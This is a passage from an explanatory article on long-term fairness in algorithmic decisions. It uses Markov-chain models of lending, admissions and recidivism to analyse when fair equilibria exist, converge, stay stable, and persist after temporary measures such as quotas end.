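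For the same reason, the subsidies that Rateike and colleagues propose for short-term unfairness don't help here. A policy aimed only at the distant future can harm people now, so they suggest improving people's scores directly while the policy takes effect. But they also show that a one-time subsidy leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, because it changes people's current scores and not their chances of moving between scores. It can make the transition to a fair state less unfair, but it can't remove an inequality in acceptance rates that the fair state itself depends on.

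B may respond less because fewer of its members have family savings. In that case, the institution is using group membership as a stand-in for wealth. Some people in A have no savings either, yet the policy gives them the lower acceptance rate. The institution could instead base its rates on savings, so that people in similar circumstances were treated alike regardless of group. It would then need reliable data on savings, and it would still give most of its loans to the applicants whom a loan helps least.

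### A steady population of changing people

In a stationary state, individuals may move quickly or slowly between being qualified and unqualified. When both groups have settled at 63.6 percent qualified, a qualified person stays qualified for ten rounds on average, and an unqualified person takes about six rounds to become qualified. Where a person started hardly matters after ten rounds, when 65 percent of those who started out qualified are qualified, compared with 61 percent of those who started out unqualified.

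Two groups can have the same share of qualified people even if individuals in one group change status much less often. Suppose both chances of changing are a fifth as large in B as in A, so that a qualified person in B becomes unqualified with probability 0.02 and an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.035. The qualified share in B is also stationary at 63.6 percent, so a comparison of the two distributions would show no difference between the groups.

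| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Average wait of an unqualified person | 6 rounds | 29 rounds |
| Qualified after ten rounds, if qualified at first | 65% | 84% |
| Qualified after ten rounds, if unqualified at first | 61% | 27% |

Unqualified people have much worse prospects in B than in A, and qualified people have better ones. If a round is a year, an unqualified 30-year-old in B can expect to wait until nearly 60 to become qualified. Anyone who judges equality by whole lives would object to this, even though the two groups have the same distribution in every round. A policymaker who cares about people's prospects therefore has to compare the groups' transition probabilities as well as their distributions.

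### Equilibria that are not fair

Two groups can each satisfy μ = μP even when there is a gap between them, as A and B do when the institution accepts half of each group. Zhang and colleagues prove that their model has at least one equilibrium if every transition probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the institution's cut-offs change smoothly with the groups' qualification rates. The theorem applies whether or not the institution uses a fairness criterion, so the fact that a population has reached equilibrium is not evidence that the equilibrium is fair.

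An unfair equilibrium can arise even when the groups start out the same. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models a college with places for fewer than half of the population. Each person is a "high" or a "low" type. The college admits high types first, fills every place, and accepts people of the same type at the same rate in both groups. This is the only rule without randomness that meets all three conditions. People who attend are more likely to be high types afterward, and the population then passes its types on to the next generation.

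In one version of the model, the group that currently has more high types also gets a slight advantage, for instance because its members have better connections. Groups that start out identical then diverge by chance, and the gap can become permanent.

A rough equivalent in the two-group model would apply the same rule to both groups: an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.2 if their group is ahead and 0.175 otherwise. If neither group is ahead, both can stay at 63.6 percent qualified. Once either group gets a lasting lead, it settles at 66.7 percent while the other stays at 63.6 percent. The same institution, treating the groups alike, can therefore have both a fair equilibrium and an unfair one.

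### Exact equality and tolerated gaps

Pokharel and colleagues find that without the extra advantage, the groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance keeps creating gaps between them, especially when the groups are small. These gaps close again, but more slowly when attending the college makes a bigger difference to people's prospects.

The equation μ = μP holds exactly for probabilities but only approximately for numbers of people. If everyone has a 63.6 percent chance of being qualified, the share who are qualified will still vary from round to round. With 10,000 people in each group, and each person's outcome independent of the others, the two groups' shares differ by more than one percentage point in about one round in seven. With 100 people in each group, that happens in about five rounds out of six. A small college that required exactly equal shares would violate that requirement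 nearly every year, even if it did nothing differently.

A policymaker can aim for a state in which gaps between groups are usually small, soon close, and favor each group equally often. Such a state can last, even though exact equality can't. Pokharel and colleagues argue that because unfairness always reappears, their result challenges the idea that fairness has an "end goal", but this goes too far if the goal allows for chance.

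Most researchers allow a gap between groups. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues count a policy as fair if the difference between the groups stays within a small tolerance at every step. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds and included one policy that allowed a gap of 0.01 and another that allowed none. Even the stricter policy equalized only the groups' expected average scores, so the actual averages could still differ by chance.

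However, a tolerance meant to allow for chance can also allow a permanent inequality. At an equilibrium the expected gap doesn't change, so if it isn't zero, it favors the same group every time. Rateike and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.01 in equal opportunity in a simulation based on American data about reoffending. When their method was given the true transition probabilities, it settled on a policy with a gap of 0.0089. If a million qualified people in each group applied for loans every year, a gap of that size would mean about 8,900 fewer loans to the same group each year. A limit on the long-run average of the signed gap would catch this, because averaging cancels out random gaps in opposite directions but not a permanent one.

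Errors in the transition probabilities can matter more than the choice of tolerance. When Rateike and colleagues estimated the probabilities from simulated records of past decisions, the gap at equilibrium averaged 0.070, seven times the limit. Their method had found a policy that would keep the population fair if the estimates were right. Updating the estimates with new data while the policy was in use reduced the gap to 0.0103. An institution that wants to keep a fair state therefore has to go on measuring it, even if the policy is meant to be permanent.

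### When no fair equilibrium exists

Sometimes no policy can hold two groups at the same level. Zhang and colleagues give a test for this, which follows from the balance between people who become qualified and people who stop being qualified. If q is a group's qualification rate at equilibrium, then

(1 − q) · g₀ = q · (1 − g₁)

Here g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person is qualified in the next round, and g₁ is the chance that a qualified person still is, each averaged over accepted and rejected people. Rearranging gives

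(1 − q) / q = (1 − g₁) / g₀

By moving its cut-off, the institution can change how many people it accepts, but not what acceptance or rejection does to them. So g₀ must lie between T₀₀ and T₀₁, the chances for rejected and accepted unqualified people, and g₁ must lie between T₁₀ and T₁₁. If acceptance helps people, the ratio on the right is lowest when the institution accepts everyone and highest when it accepts nobody:

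(1 − T₁₁) / T₀₁ ≤ (1 − q) / q ≤ (1 − T₁₀) / T₀₀

If acceptance discourages people, the two ends of the interval swap. Each group has its own interval. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the two intervals overlap, the institution can bring both groups to any qualification rate in the overlap by choosing a cut-off rule for each group. If the intervals do not overlap, no cut-offs can make the two rates equal.

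In the two-group model, the interval for (1 − q)/q runs from 0.25 to 1 in A and from 0.5 to 1 in B. Turned back into qualification rates, the possibilities are:

| | Accepting nobody | Accepting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% |
| Group B | 50% | 66.7% |
| Group B with less secure qualifications | 25% | 40% |

The groups in the first two rows can both settle at any level from 50 to 66.7 percent. They can't both settle at 75 percent, although A could reach that level alone.

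In the last row, a qualified person in B stays qualified with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, perhaps because people in B lose their jobs more often. B's interval then runs from 1.5 to 3 and no longer overlaps A's. Even if the institution accepted everyone in B and nobody in A, which few people would call fair, B would settle at 40 percent and A at 50.

In this case, the two groups can't stay equal even if their qualification rates are allowed to change over time. Suppose both groups start at 30 percent qualified. The institution can bring both to 34 percent in the next round by accepting nobody in A and 86 percent of B. In the round after that, A rises to at least 37.2 percent whatever the institution does, while B can reach at most 37.0 percent. The gap then keeps growing, because in the long run the institution can't hold A below 50 percent or B above 40 percent.

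The test assumes that the institution may use a different cut-off for each group and does not have to treat the groups equally in every round. Requiring equal treatment in every round leaves fewer possibilities. With equal lotteries, the overlap between the first two rows shrinks to a single point, at 50 percent, where the institution accepts nobody. The test also covers only cases in which acceptance either helps both qualified and unqualified people or discourages both.

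For more complicated models there may be no simple test, and a policymaker has to search for a suitable policy by computer. Rateike and colleagues argue that if their optimization problem has no solution, no other method will find a policy that keeps the desired state under the same assumptions about how people respond. This is true because any such policy must satisfy the same equation. But a failed search is weaker evidence that no such policy exists, because a program can miss a solution.

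If there really is no solution, Rateike and colleagues advise policymakers to redefine the fair state or to consider goals that don't require the population to settle. The second option would suit the lender with good and bad years, whose groups stay equal but never settle. It would not help when B has less secure qualifications, because the gap then persists under every sequence of policies.

A policymaker can always reach a fair state by redefining it loosely enough, so they have to explain why the new target is still fair. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, accepting everyone in B and nobody in A would count as fair. If the institution aimed for equal opportunity instead of equal qualification rates, any lottery with the same odds for both groups would succeed. With half of each group accepted, A's qualification rate would settle at 71 percent and B's at 33 percent. The alternative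 is to change the transition probabilities by supporting the people concerned. If B's qualified members stayed qualified with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7, the two groups' ranges would just meet, at 50 percent.

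## Whether a fair state is reached and regained after a disturbance

Even if a fair equilibrium exists, the population may never reach it, and a recession or a run of bad luck may push it away again. Four properties of an equilibrium matter here:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Existence | At least one state repeats itself under the policy |
| Uniqueness | No other state does |
| Convergence | The population approaches that state wherever it starts |
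| Stability | The population returns to it after a small disturbance |

If a population converges to the same equilibrium from every starting point, there can be no other equilibrium, because a population that started at a second one would stay there. A model with only one equilibrium may still fail to converge to it, however. Zhang and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium if acceptance and rejection have similar enough effects on people's later qualifications, but they warn that qualification rates may still swing back and forth without settling.

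There can also be more than one stable state. In an earlier example, a group moved toward being 80 percent qualified if institutions accepted more than half of its members, and toward 20 percent otherwise. If institutions accept exactly the qualified people, both levels are stable. A group at 80 percent recovers from a fall to 60 percent, but after a fall to 45 percent it continues down to 20 percent and stays there.

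### Convergence under a fixed policy

If neither the policy nor people's responses change, each group is a Markov chain, and the convergence theorem behind the earlier example with good and poor credit covers all four properties. Rateike and colleagues use the standard names for the theorem's two conditions. The chain must be *irreducible*, meaning that every position can be reached from every other, and *aperiodic*, meaning that the numbers of steps in which a person can return to a position have no common divisor greater than 1.

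A lender's policy can prevent a chain from being irreducible. Suppose there are three credit scores. The bank refuses everyone with a low score, and a refusal leaves the score unchanged. Everyone with a middle score gets a loan; 70 percent repay and move up to a high score, and the rest default and drop to a low one. People with a high score always repay and keep it. If everyone in group A starts with a middle score, 70 percent of A ends up with a high score. If half of group B starts with a middle score and half with a low one, only 35 percent of B ends up with a high score. The bank applies the same rule to both groups and they respond alike, but the gap is permanent because nobody can leave a low score.

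Irreducibility is a stronger condition than convergence needs. If the bank also lent to a few low scorers each year and some of them repaid, everyone would eventually reach a high score, whatever score they started with. The chain would still not be irreducible, because nobody could move back down.

If all loans last one year, the share of borrowers can cycle. When the bank lends to every applicant and every borrower applies again the year after, people alternate between applying and borrowing. They can return to either position only after an even number of years, so the chain is not aperiodic. If 30 percent of a group borrows this year, 70 percent borrows next year, then 30 percent again. If the bank refuses a tenth of applicants at random, some people apply two years in a row and the cycle breaks. The share of borrowers then goes from 30 to 63, 33 and 60 percent, and approaches 47 percent.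 The theorem guarantees that the share settles, but not how soon.

The theorem also covers recovery, because a disturbance gives the chain a new starting point. In the two-group model, an institution that accepts 25 percent of A and 75 percent of B keeps both groups at 63.6 percent qualified. If a recession lowers B's qualified share to 50 percent, the gap of 13.6 points shrinks to 72.5 percent of its size in each round. The gap is 9.9 points after one round and 7.2 after two, and it falls below one point in the ninth.

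This recovery depends on the transition probabilities staying the same. If the recession also permanently lowered a qualified B member's chance of staying qualified from 0.9 to 0.85, B would settle at 54 percent instead, and the same policy would maintain that unfair state just as reliably.

### Choosing a policy that converges

Rateike and colleagues build the theorem's conditions into the search for a policy. Their general problem is:

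minimize J(μ, τ) subject to C(μ, τ) ≥ 0 and C_conv(P) ≥ 0

τ is the policy, P is the table of transition probabilities it produces in each group, and μ is the stationary distribution of P. J is the quantity the policymaker wants to keep low, C expresses the fairness requirements, and C_conv requires the chains to converge. Fairness and profit are measured only at the stationary distribution.

For a bank that wants the most profit under equal opportunity, the problem becomes:

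maximize Σ g · μ(x) · τ(x) · (ρ(x) − c)

subject to an equal opportunity gap of at most ε, and convergence

The sum runs over the scores in both groups, g is a group's share of the population, and ρ(x) is the chance of repayment at score x. The bank gains 1 − c from a repaid loan and loses c on a default. With c = 0.8 it breaks even at a four-fifths chance of repayment, like the bank in the earlier examples.

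The program checks convergence with n possible scores by requiring every entry in the nth power of the table P to be positive. This means that a person at any score can reach every score in exactly n steps. Rateike and colleagues treat this test as exact, but some chains that converge need more than n steps and so fail it. This can't happen if people always have some chance of keeping their present score.

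They tried the method on FICO credit scores, grouped into four bands, with c = 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.01. The program found a policy for the score distributions in the data. They then applied this policy unchanged for 200 steps to populations with randomly chosen starting distributions. The populations took different paths and amounts of time, but all ended at the same distribution, with an equal opportunity gap within the tolerance.

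Because Rateike and colleagues supplied the transition probabilities themselves, the theorem guaranteed convergence for any policy that passed the check. The test shows that the program can find such a policy, but it doesn't show that real borrowers would behave this way. It also illustrates how a lender could derive a policy from another lender's records, even if its applicants had very different scores, as long as people with the same score repaid at the same rate and gained or lost points in the same way.

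The fixed policy also compared well with lenders that retrained their models at every step. Those lenders' profits and fairness varied widely over time, and the one required to consider equal opportunity ended up lending to everyone. The fixed policy reached the same level of fairness and earned only slightly less than a lender with no fairness requirement.

But convergence only means that a policy leads to one state. That state can be unfair if the estimated transition probabilities are wrong, as in Rateike and colleagues' simulation about reoffending.

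### Rates that never settle

An institution that recalculates its policy each round may keep overreacting to the last round's result. Zhang and colleagues found this in a simulation based on COMPAS, a set of American records about reoffending. A court jails the people whose predicted risk is highest, and jail changes their chance of reoffending later. In 29 percent of the 125 sets of transition probabilities in which jail reduced reoffending, the reoffending rate never settled. This share fell to 12 percent when the court set a higher risk threshold for jail and rose to 36 percent when it set a lower one. The rate did not swing this way in the settings where jail made reoffending more likely.

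A small example shows the mechanism. Let next year's reoffending rate be

0.7 − 0.6 × (share jailed)

The court jails nobody if this year's rate is 30 percent or less and everyone if it is 50 percent or more. In between, the share jailed rises evenly, so the court jails half at a rate of 40 percent. A rate of 40 percent is the only equilibrium, because jailing half leads to 40 percent again. But if the rate is 41 percent one year, it goes to 37, 49 and then 13 percent over the next three years. The court then jails nobody, the rate jumps to 70 percent, the court jails everyone, and the rate falls to 10 percent. The rate alternates between 10 and 70 percent from then on.

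Near the equilibrium, each deviation is three times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. If the court instead jailed a share equal to the current reoffending rate, each deviation would be 0.6 times the last, and the rate would settle at about 44 percent. A rule with a single rate is stable if the multiplier from one deviation to the next is between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues give a similar guarantee for two groups if each round brings any two possible states closer by at least a fixed proportion.

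In their additional experiments, the swings occurred mostly when jail cut the chance of reoffending by more than half and many people who had not reoffended would do so if left free. A small change in whom the court jails then has a large effect on next year's rate.

A fixed policy would prevent the swings. If the court in the example always jailed half, the rate would be 40 percent from the next year on. A fixed cut-off would also prevent them in Zhang and colleagues' model, because it turns each group into an ordinary two-position chain that converges. But a fixed cut-off can't respond when the transition probabilities change.

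Oscillation isn't always unfair between groups. The two groups in the example remain equal if they reach 70 percent in the same years, but if one is at 10 percent when the other is at 70, the gap is 60 points every year and the groups alternate at the higher rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the groups in their detailed experiments, so their figures don't show which case is more common.

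Where acceptance helps people, a rise in qualification makes the institution accept more of them, which raises qualification further. Rates then tend to keep moving in one direction until they settle. The more likely problem in this case is that the level they settle at can depend on where they started.

### Fair equilibria that don't last

A fair equilibrium can be so fragile that any lead by one group grows. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this for services such as speech recognition. The provider retrains its model each round to minimize the average error over its current users. As in the earlier example of voice assistants, people who get poor results tend to leave, and the next model serves their group worse. The number of users in a group changes by the rule

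next users = current users × ν(error) + new users

where ν is the share who stay, which falls as the error rises.

In their simplest example, every user in one group needs the answer 1 and every user in the other needs −1. The model gives everyone the same answer θ, and a user's error is the squared distance from θ to the answer they need. The fraction of users who stay is ν(error) = e^(−error). The average error is lowest when θ is the mean of the answers that current users need. When the groups are the same size, θ is 0, both groups have an error of 1, and 37 percent of each stay. If 100 new users join each group every round, both groups remain at about 158 users.

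This equilibrium is perfectly fair, but it isn't stable. Suppose the first group is 1 percent larger than 158 and the second 1 percent smaller. The best average answer moves to 0.01, so the error falls to 0.98 in the larger group and rises to 1.02 in the smaller one. More of the larger group then stay, and its lead grows to 1.1 percent. While the lead is small, each round multiplies it by 3/e, or 1.10, so it doubles about every seven rounds. Eventually θ approaches 1 and the larger group keeps growing. The smaller group is left with about 102 users, nearly all of whom have just joined and will leave after one round.

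Hashimoto and colleagues' general test for instability compares two numbers. The first measures how strongly a shift in the mix of users changes the groups' errors. The second is higher when more users leave each round anyway and when their decision to stay depends less on error. The fair equilibrium is unstable if the first number is larger. In this example the first is 4 and the second is 3.4, so the equilibrium is unstable.

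The provider can fix the example by minimizing the error of whichever group is worse off. The best answer is then 0 no matter how large each group is, both groups keep 37 percent of their users, and each round reduces any lead to 37 percent of its size. In practice, however, a speech recognition company often doesn't know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average error over all ways of reweighting the users within a set limit. The training program does this by ignoring users whose error is below a cut-off η and squaring the excess for the rest:

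minimize the average of (error − η)², counting only errors above η

If the limit is wide enough for the smallest group, this worst case is at least as high as the average error in any group. Keeping it low therefore keeps every group's average error low, even without group labels.

A simulation started with two equally large clusters of users, and one simple classifier could serve both well. Ordinary training was accurate for both clusters at first, but in most runs, accuracy for the cluster that became the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept the minority's accuracy at about 80 percent.

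Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. One thousand online workers retyped tweets using these systems and reported whether they would keep using them. The robust method raised the share who would stay from 70 to 85 percent for the African-American English tweets and lowered it slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The researchers fed these answers into a simulation of user numbers instead of following users over time. They also assigned the workers to a dialect, so the study doesn't show whether actual speakers would have stayed.

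Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans and admissions, because the people with the highest errors may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. High errors can also come from bad data or from an attacker imitating a neglected minority.

Later work shows that a stable state can itself be the problem. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example much like the last one, in which two groups start with 70 and 30 percent of users. The larger group's share p changes by

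next p = p + 0.1 × (2p − 1)

An even split is an equilibrium, but the larger group's lead grows by a fifth each round, and after six rounds only that group is left. The system is then stable in the technical sense that retraining no longer changes it. Jin and colleagues also find that applying common remedies at every round of retraining can keep the system from settling. These remedies include standard versions of the robust method and a penalty on the difference between the groups' errors. They propose alternatives and prove that these can improve fairness and still converge. Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy works in their own examples, but a provider therefore can't assume that it will stabilize every system.

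Sometimes balance between the groups is not an equilibrium at all. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* describes a platform with 1,000 users, 495 of them from group 1 and 505 from group 2. In each round, users in group 1 have a 40 percent chance of getting a recommendation and users in group 2 have a 50 percent chance. Everyone who doesn't get one leaves, and a new user takes their place, who belongs to each group with a probability equal to that group's current share. If x is group 1's share, then on average

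next x = x · (0.9 + 0.1x)

Group 1's share falls from 49.5 percent to 26 percent after ten rounds and 11 percent after twenty. Starting at exactly 50 percent would make almost no difference. Equal recommendation rates would remove this drift but would not restore a lost balance. The expected share would stay at its current level, and random changes would eventually leave only one group.

The success of a policy that favors a group can also depend on the group's initial share of applicants. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) simulates institutions that admit more people from an under-represented group than its share of applicants. If applications follow admissions, the group's share of applicants rises toward the target. If people apply because they see role models, the share can fall toward zero when the group starts small enough, though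 the argument for this result is approximate.

### Leads that arise by chance

Fragile equilibria matter because random variation always disturbs them. In Pokharel and colleagues' college model, described earlier, the groups are identical and the college treats them alike. The college can admit a share α of the population, and someone who attends is a high type afterward with probability p. If the college has room for all the high types, nobody it rejects becomes one. The share of high types in the next generation is then αp, and the expected equilibrium share in each group is also αp. With α = 0.30 and p = 0.90, both groups settle at 27 percent, even if one starts at 10 percent and the other at 70.

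Once the total has reached that level, the expected gap between the groups changes by

next gap = gap × (1 − α)p / (1 − αp)

With the same figures, the gap shrinks by about 14 percent each generation, so it halves in about five generations. If p is 0.99, halving it takes about 48.

With 100 people in each group, Pokharel and colleagues' formulas give chance gaps with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points for either value of p, but the gaps last ten times as long when p is 0.99. The gaps are more serious when places are scarce. In simulations with places for a tenth of the population and about 10 people in each group, the largest gap in 100 generations was on average close to the maximum, where one group has all the high types. With about 100 people in each group, it was still about half as large. Pokharel and colleagues note that university admissions usually involve too many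 people for chance alone to matter much, but that it can matter more when a few colleagues compete for a promotion.

These gaps close because being ahead brings a group no further benefit. In the other version of the model, people whom the college rejects have an extra chance ε of being high types if their group is ahead. The result depends on how ε compares with a threshold:

2α(1 − p) / (1 − 2α)

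To see where this comes from, suppose group A already has all the places. Because the groups are equally large, a share 2α of A attends, and a share p of those people are high types afterward. The remaining 1 − 2α of A don't attend, but a share ε of them become high types anyway. A can fill every place again if

2αp + (1 − 2α)ε ≥ 2α

and solving for ε gives the threshold. If ε is at least that large, A ends up with a high-type share of 2α(p − ε) + ε and B with none. The college then has no room for anyone from B, although it always admits high types at the same rate in both groups.

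For α = 0.30 and p = 0.90, the threshold is 0.15. Smaller advantages also leave permanent gaps. With ε = 0.03, the equations give about 35 percent high types in A and 20 percent in B, so a three-point advantage for rejected people becomes a 15-point gap between the groups. If the groups start out equal, which one gets ahead is random.

Pokharel and colleagues checked the result in a more detailed simulation with 500 people in each group, where ability was a number and attending college raised it by 1 on average. Without the extra advantage, each group received about half of the places in the long run. When rejected members of the leading group received an average advantage of 0.06, that group got about 60 percent of the places, and with an advantage of 0.24 or more, the group often got over 70 percent. Adding places reduced the inequality but did not eliminate it.

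The exact figures depend on strong assumptions. In the simple model, a rejected low type can't rise at all unless their group is ahead, which makes it unusually hard to catch up. In the two-group model, unqualified people always have some chance to improve, and in a roughly equivalent case the same kind of advantage led to a gap of only three points.

### Keeping a fair state despite chance

The two-group model has no such advantage, so its fair state at 63.6 percent can last in the sense given earlier: gaps are usually small, favor each group equally often and soon close. How small they are depends on the size of the groups. If each group has N people whose outcomes are independent, the gap between the groups' qualification rates has a standard deviation of

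√(2 × 0.636 × 0.364 / N)

This is about 6.8 percentage points for 100 people per group and 0.7 points for 10,000. A college with 100 people in each group can expect the gap to stay within about 13 points in 19 rounds out of 20. With 10,000 in each group, the limit is 1.3 points. Over enough rounds, both colleges will exceed their limits by chance.

Like the tolerances discussed earlier, such a limit can hide a permanent inequality. If A had a permanent advantage of 5 points, the smaller college would still be within 13 points in nearly nine rounds out of ten. Averaging the signed gaps would reveal the advantage slowly. Each gap carries over into the next, so neighboring rounds add little new information, and the college would need about 45 rounds of data before an average gap of 5 points was twice its standard deviation.

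The gaps must also close. After a chance gap of 10 points, the two-group model predicts a gap of 7.3 points in the next round and 5.3 in the one after, apart from new random changes. Pokharel and colleagues prove that in their model the gap falls below a chosen size with high probability after a certain time. With the same α and p as before, their proof requires more than 17,000 people in each group to guarantee a gap below 5 points with 95 percent probability. This requirement is very cautious, since their normal approximation suggests that about 330 would be enough.

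Whether gaps shrink matters most when there are many small institutions. Across 100 colleges, each with 100 people from each group, chance gaps mostly cancel, and the overall gap has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But if a lead brought a lasting advantage within each college, group A might be permanently ahead in half of them and group B in the other half. Most students would then attend a college with a lasting inequality, even though the overall gap would look just as small.

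### Detecting a lapse

An institution that monitors its results has to tell whether a gap is due to chance or to a change in how people respond. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, developed a program that updates its estimate of unfairness after each decision in a single long sequence, with a margin of error that holds with a chosen probability. The program can check demographic parity or equal opportunity, and compare expected credit scores. It doesn't need all the lender's information. In their lending example, it receives each applicant's group and the decision but not the score.

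These guarantees require the system to be at its stationary distribution already, with fixed transition probabilities and no cycles. The user must also know an upper limit on its mixing time, which is how long the starting point continues to noticeably affect the system's state. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether a settled state is fair than to detecting that the state has started to change, because recent rounds have little effect on an average that includes all the earlier ones. After 1,000 rounds with no gap, 50 rounds with a gap of 10 points raise the overall average by only about half a point. Henzinger and colleagues refer to their related work on systems that change over time. A simpler remedy is to compare recent rounds with earlier ones, although this widens the margin of error.

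A small gap between groups can go unnoticed for a long time when the groups are small. Suppose acceptance becomes less useful in B, so that an unqualified person who wins the lottery becomes qualified with probability 0.18 instead of 0.20. The qualified share of B then settles at 61.5 percent, about 2 points below A. With 10,000 people in each group, 2 points is three times the standard deviation of the gap in one round, so the institution would soon notice it. With 100 people in each group, the institution would have to average the gap over about 260 rounds before the standard deviation of the average fell to 1 point, half the size of the gap.

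The institution could detect the change sooner by tracking how many of the unqualified people it accepts become qualified. With 100 people in B, it accepts about 27 unqualified people each round. On average, 5.5 of them should become qualified, but after the change only 4.9 do. If the institution can follow these people up, the shortfall reaches twice its standard deviation after about 60 rounds. With 10,000 people in B, this takes one round, whereas the gap between the groups takes about four rounds to reach the same threshold. Tracking transitions is faster because the transition rate changes immediately, while the qualification rate changes gradually and also reflects random changes among everyone else.

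An alarm set at twice the standard deviation will also go off in about one round in 20 when nothing has changed. An institution that revised its policy after every alarm would often react to chance, and a strong enough reaction could start swings like those Zhang and colleagues found. Waiting a few rounds to see whether the gap shrinks reduces this risk, but if the lapse is real, the delay harms people in the disadvantaged group.

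## Whether a fair state lasts when special measures end

Governments often intend quotas and subsidies to be temporary. Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, gives two examples. In 2003 the US Supreme Court expected colleges to no longer need racial preferences in admissions 25 years later. India reserves legislative seats for its lowest castes under a law with an end date, which parliament has postponed several times. A temporary measure is enough only if the groups stay closer together after it ends.

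### Changing scores and changing chances

Rateike and colleagues distinguish a one-time subsidy, which does not change the stationary distribution, from measures that can change it by altering the transition probabilities. Besides a new lending policy, these measures include regulating the cost of credit, which affects how many borrowers repay, and advising rejected applicants on how to improve their scores, which affects how those scores change after a rejection.

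In the two-group model, an institution that accepts half of each group by lottery keeps A at 71.4 percent qualified and B at 60 percent. It could close the gap immediately with a one-time training program that raises B to 71.4 percent. Or it could give accepted people in B lasting support, such as mentoring, so that acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified by 0.3, as in A, instead of 0.1.

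| Round | B after one training program | B with lasting support |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 68.6% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 70.1% |
| Eventually | 60.0% | 71.4% |

Five rounds after the training program, the gap is back to 8.7 points. With support, it shrinks to 1.3 points. An institution that provided both the program and the support would keep the groups equal from the start.

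The training program still adds a total of about 46 rounds of being qualified for every 100 people in B before its effect disappears. To hold B at 71.4 percent by training alone, the institution would have to qualify another 2.9 people per 100 in every round. Such a permanent program amounts to changing the transition probabilities.

Support also has to be permanent. If the institution withdraws it once the groups are equal, B declines just as it does after the training program. When there is only one equilibrium, a temporary measure of either kind has only temporary effects, unless it changes something that stays changed after the measure ends.

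Rateike and colleagues tested both kinds of measure on their simulated borrowers, with the bank's lending policy fixed. In one experiment they shifted the credit scores of several populations at step 3, as a recession or a subsidy might. The shift moved one population further from equal opportunity and lengthened its path to equilibrium, while another became fair at step 7 and stayed fair. All the populations ended at the same distributions they would have reached without the shift.

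In the other experiment, rejected applicants received advice from step 3 onward on how to improve their chances next time. The populations then settled at a different equilibrium, where the bank accepted about 94 percent of the people likely to repay instead of 81 percent. Both equilibria were within the fairness limit, so the advice led to more loans for creditworthy people rather than a fairer final state. Rateike and colleagues chose the effect of the advice, so the 13-point rise isn't an estimate of what real advice would achieve.

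### When a temporary push is enough

The argument that temporary measures have no permanent effect assumes a fixed policy and a single equilibrium. If institutions accept more of a group as it becomes better qualified, the group may have several stable equilibria, and a temporary measure can move it from one to another.

In the earlier example with stable levels at 20 and 80 percent qualified, institutions accept exactly the qualified people. If more than half of the group is qualified, the qualified share moves halfway toward 80 percent in each round. Otherwise, it moves halfway toward 20 percent. A training program that lifts the share from 20 to 45 percent therefore has no lasting effect, because the share then falls back toward 20 percent. A program that lifts it to 55 percent is enough, because the share then rises to 67.5 percent in the next round and continues toward 80 percent without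 further help.

A quota can work in the same way if it lasts long enough. Suppose the government makes institutions accept 60 percent of the group. The qualified share rises from 20 to 50 percent after one round and to 65 percent after two. If the quota ends after one round, institutions go back to accepting only the qualified half of the group. That is slightly too few to sustain the gain, and the qualified share falls back to 20 percent. If the quota ends after two rounds, the share continues rising to 80 percent.

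### Employers' beliefs and workers' investment

That example assumes two equilibria. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show how they can arise from the choices of employers and workers, even if the groups start out identical.

In their model, employers want to give a demanding job only to qualified workers, but they see only a worker's group and an imperfect test result. Workers become qualified by making an investment, such as putting effort into school, which is harder for some people than for others. If employers believe that few people in a group are qualified, they demand better test results from that group. Investing then does less to improve its members' chances of getting the job, so fewer of them invest, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct.

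Let π be the share of a group that employers believe is qualified, and s(π) the test standard they set because of that belief. If the job is worth ω to a worker, the benefit of investing is

β(s) = ω · [P(meets s | qualified) − P(meets s | unqualified)]

Everyone whose cost is no higher than this benefit invests. If G(c) is the share of the group with a cost of at most c, the employers' belief confirms itself when

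π = G(β(s(π)))

This equation can have several solutions, and two groups with the same costs can be at different ones. No single employer can change this, because workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet.

In one of Coate and Loury's examples, workers take a test whose result is pass, fail or unclear. Qualified workers pass 60 percent of the time, unqualified workers fail 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. The job is worth 0.75 to a worker, and workers' costs of investing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share who invest equals the benefit of investing. An employer gains 1 from placing a qualified worker in the job and loses 2 from placing an unqualified one. It is therefore worth accepting workers with unclear results only from a group that is at least half qualified.

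Employers accept unclear results from group W but reject them from group B. Investing raises a W worker's chance of getting the job from 20 to 100 percent, which is worth 0.60, so 60 percent of W workers invest. It raises a B worker's chance from 0 to 60 percent, which is worth 0.45, so 45 percent of B workers invest. Employers' beliefs about both groups are correct, and 68 percent of W workers get the job compared with 27 percent of B workers.

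Now the government requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group. If B makes up only 5 percent of workers, the cheapest way to comply is to leave W's standard alone and lower B's. Employers accept everyone in B with unclear results and, at first, 27 percent of those who failed. Qualified workers in B are now certain to get the job, which encourages investment, but unqualified workers also have a much better chance, which discourages it slightly more. B's qualified share drops to 44 percent and eventually to 40, when employers accept a third of the people in B who fail.

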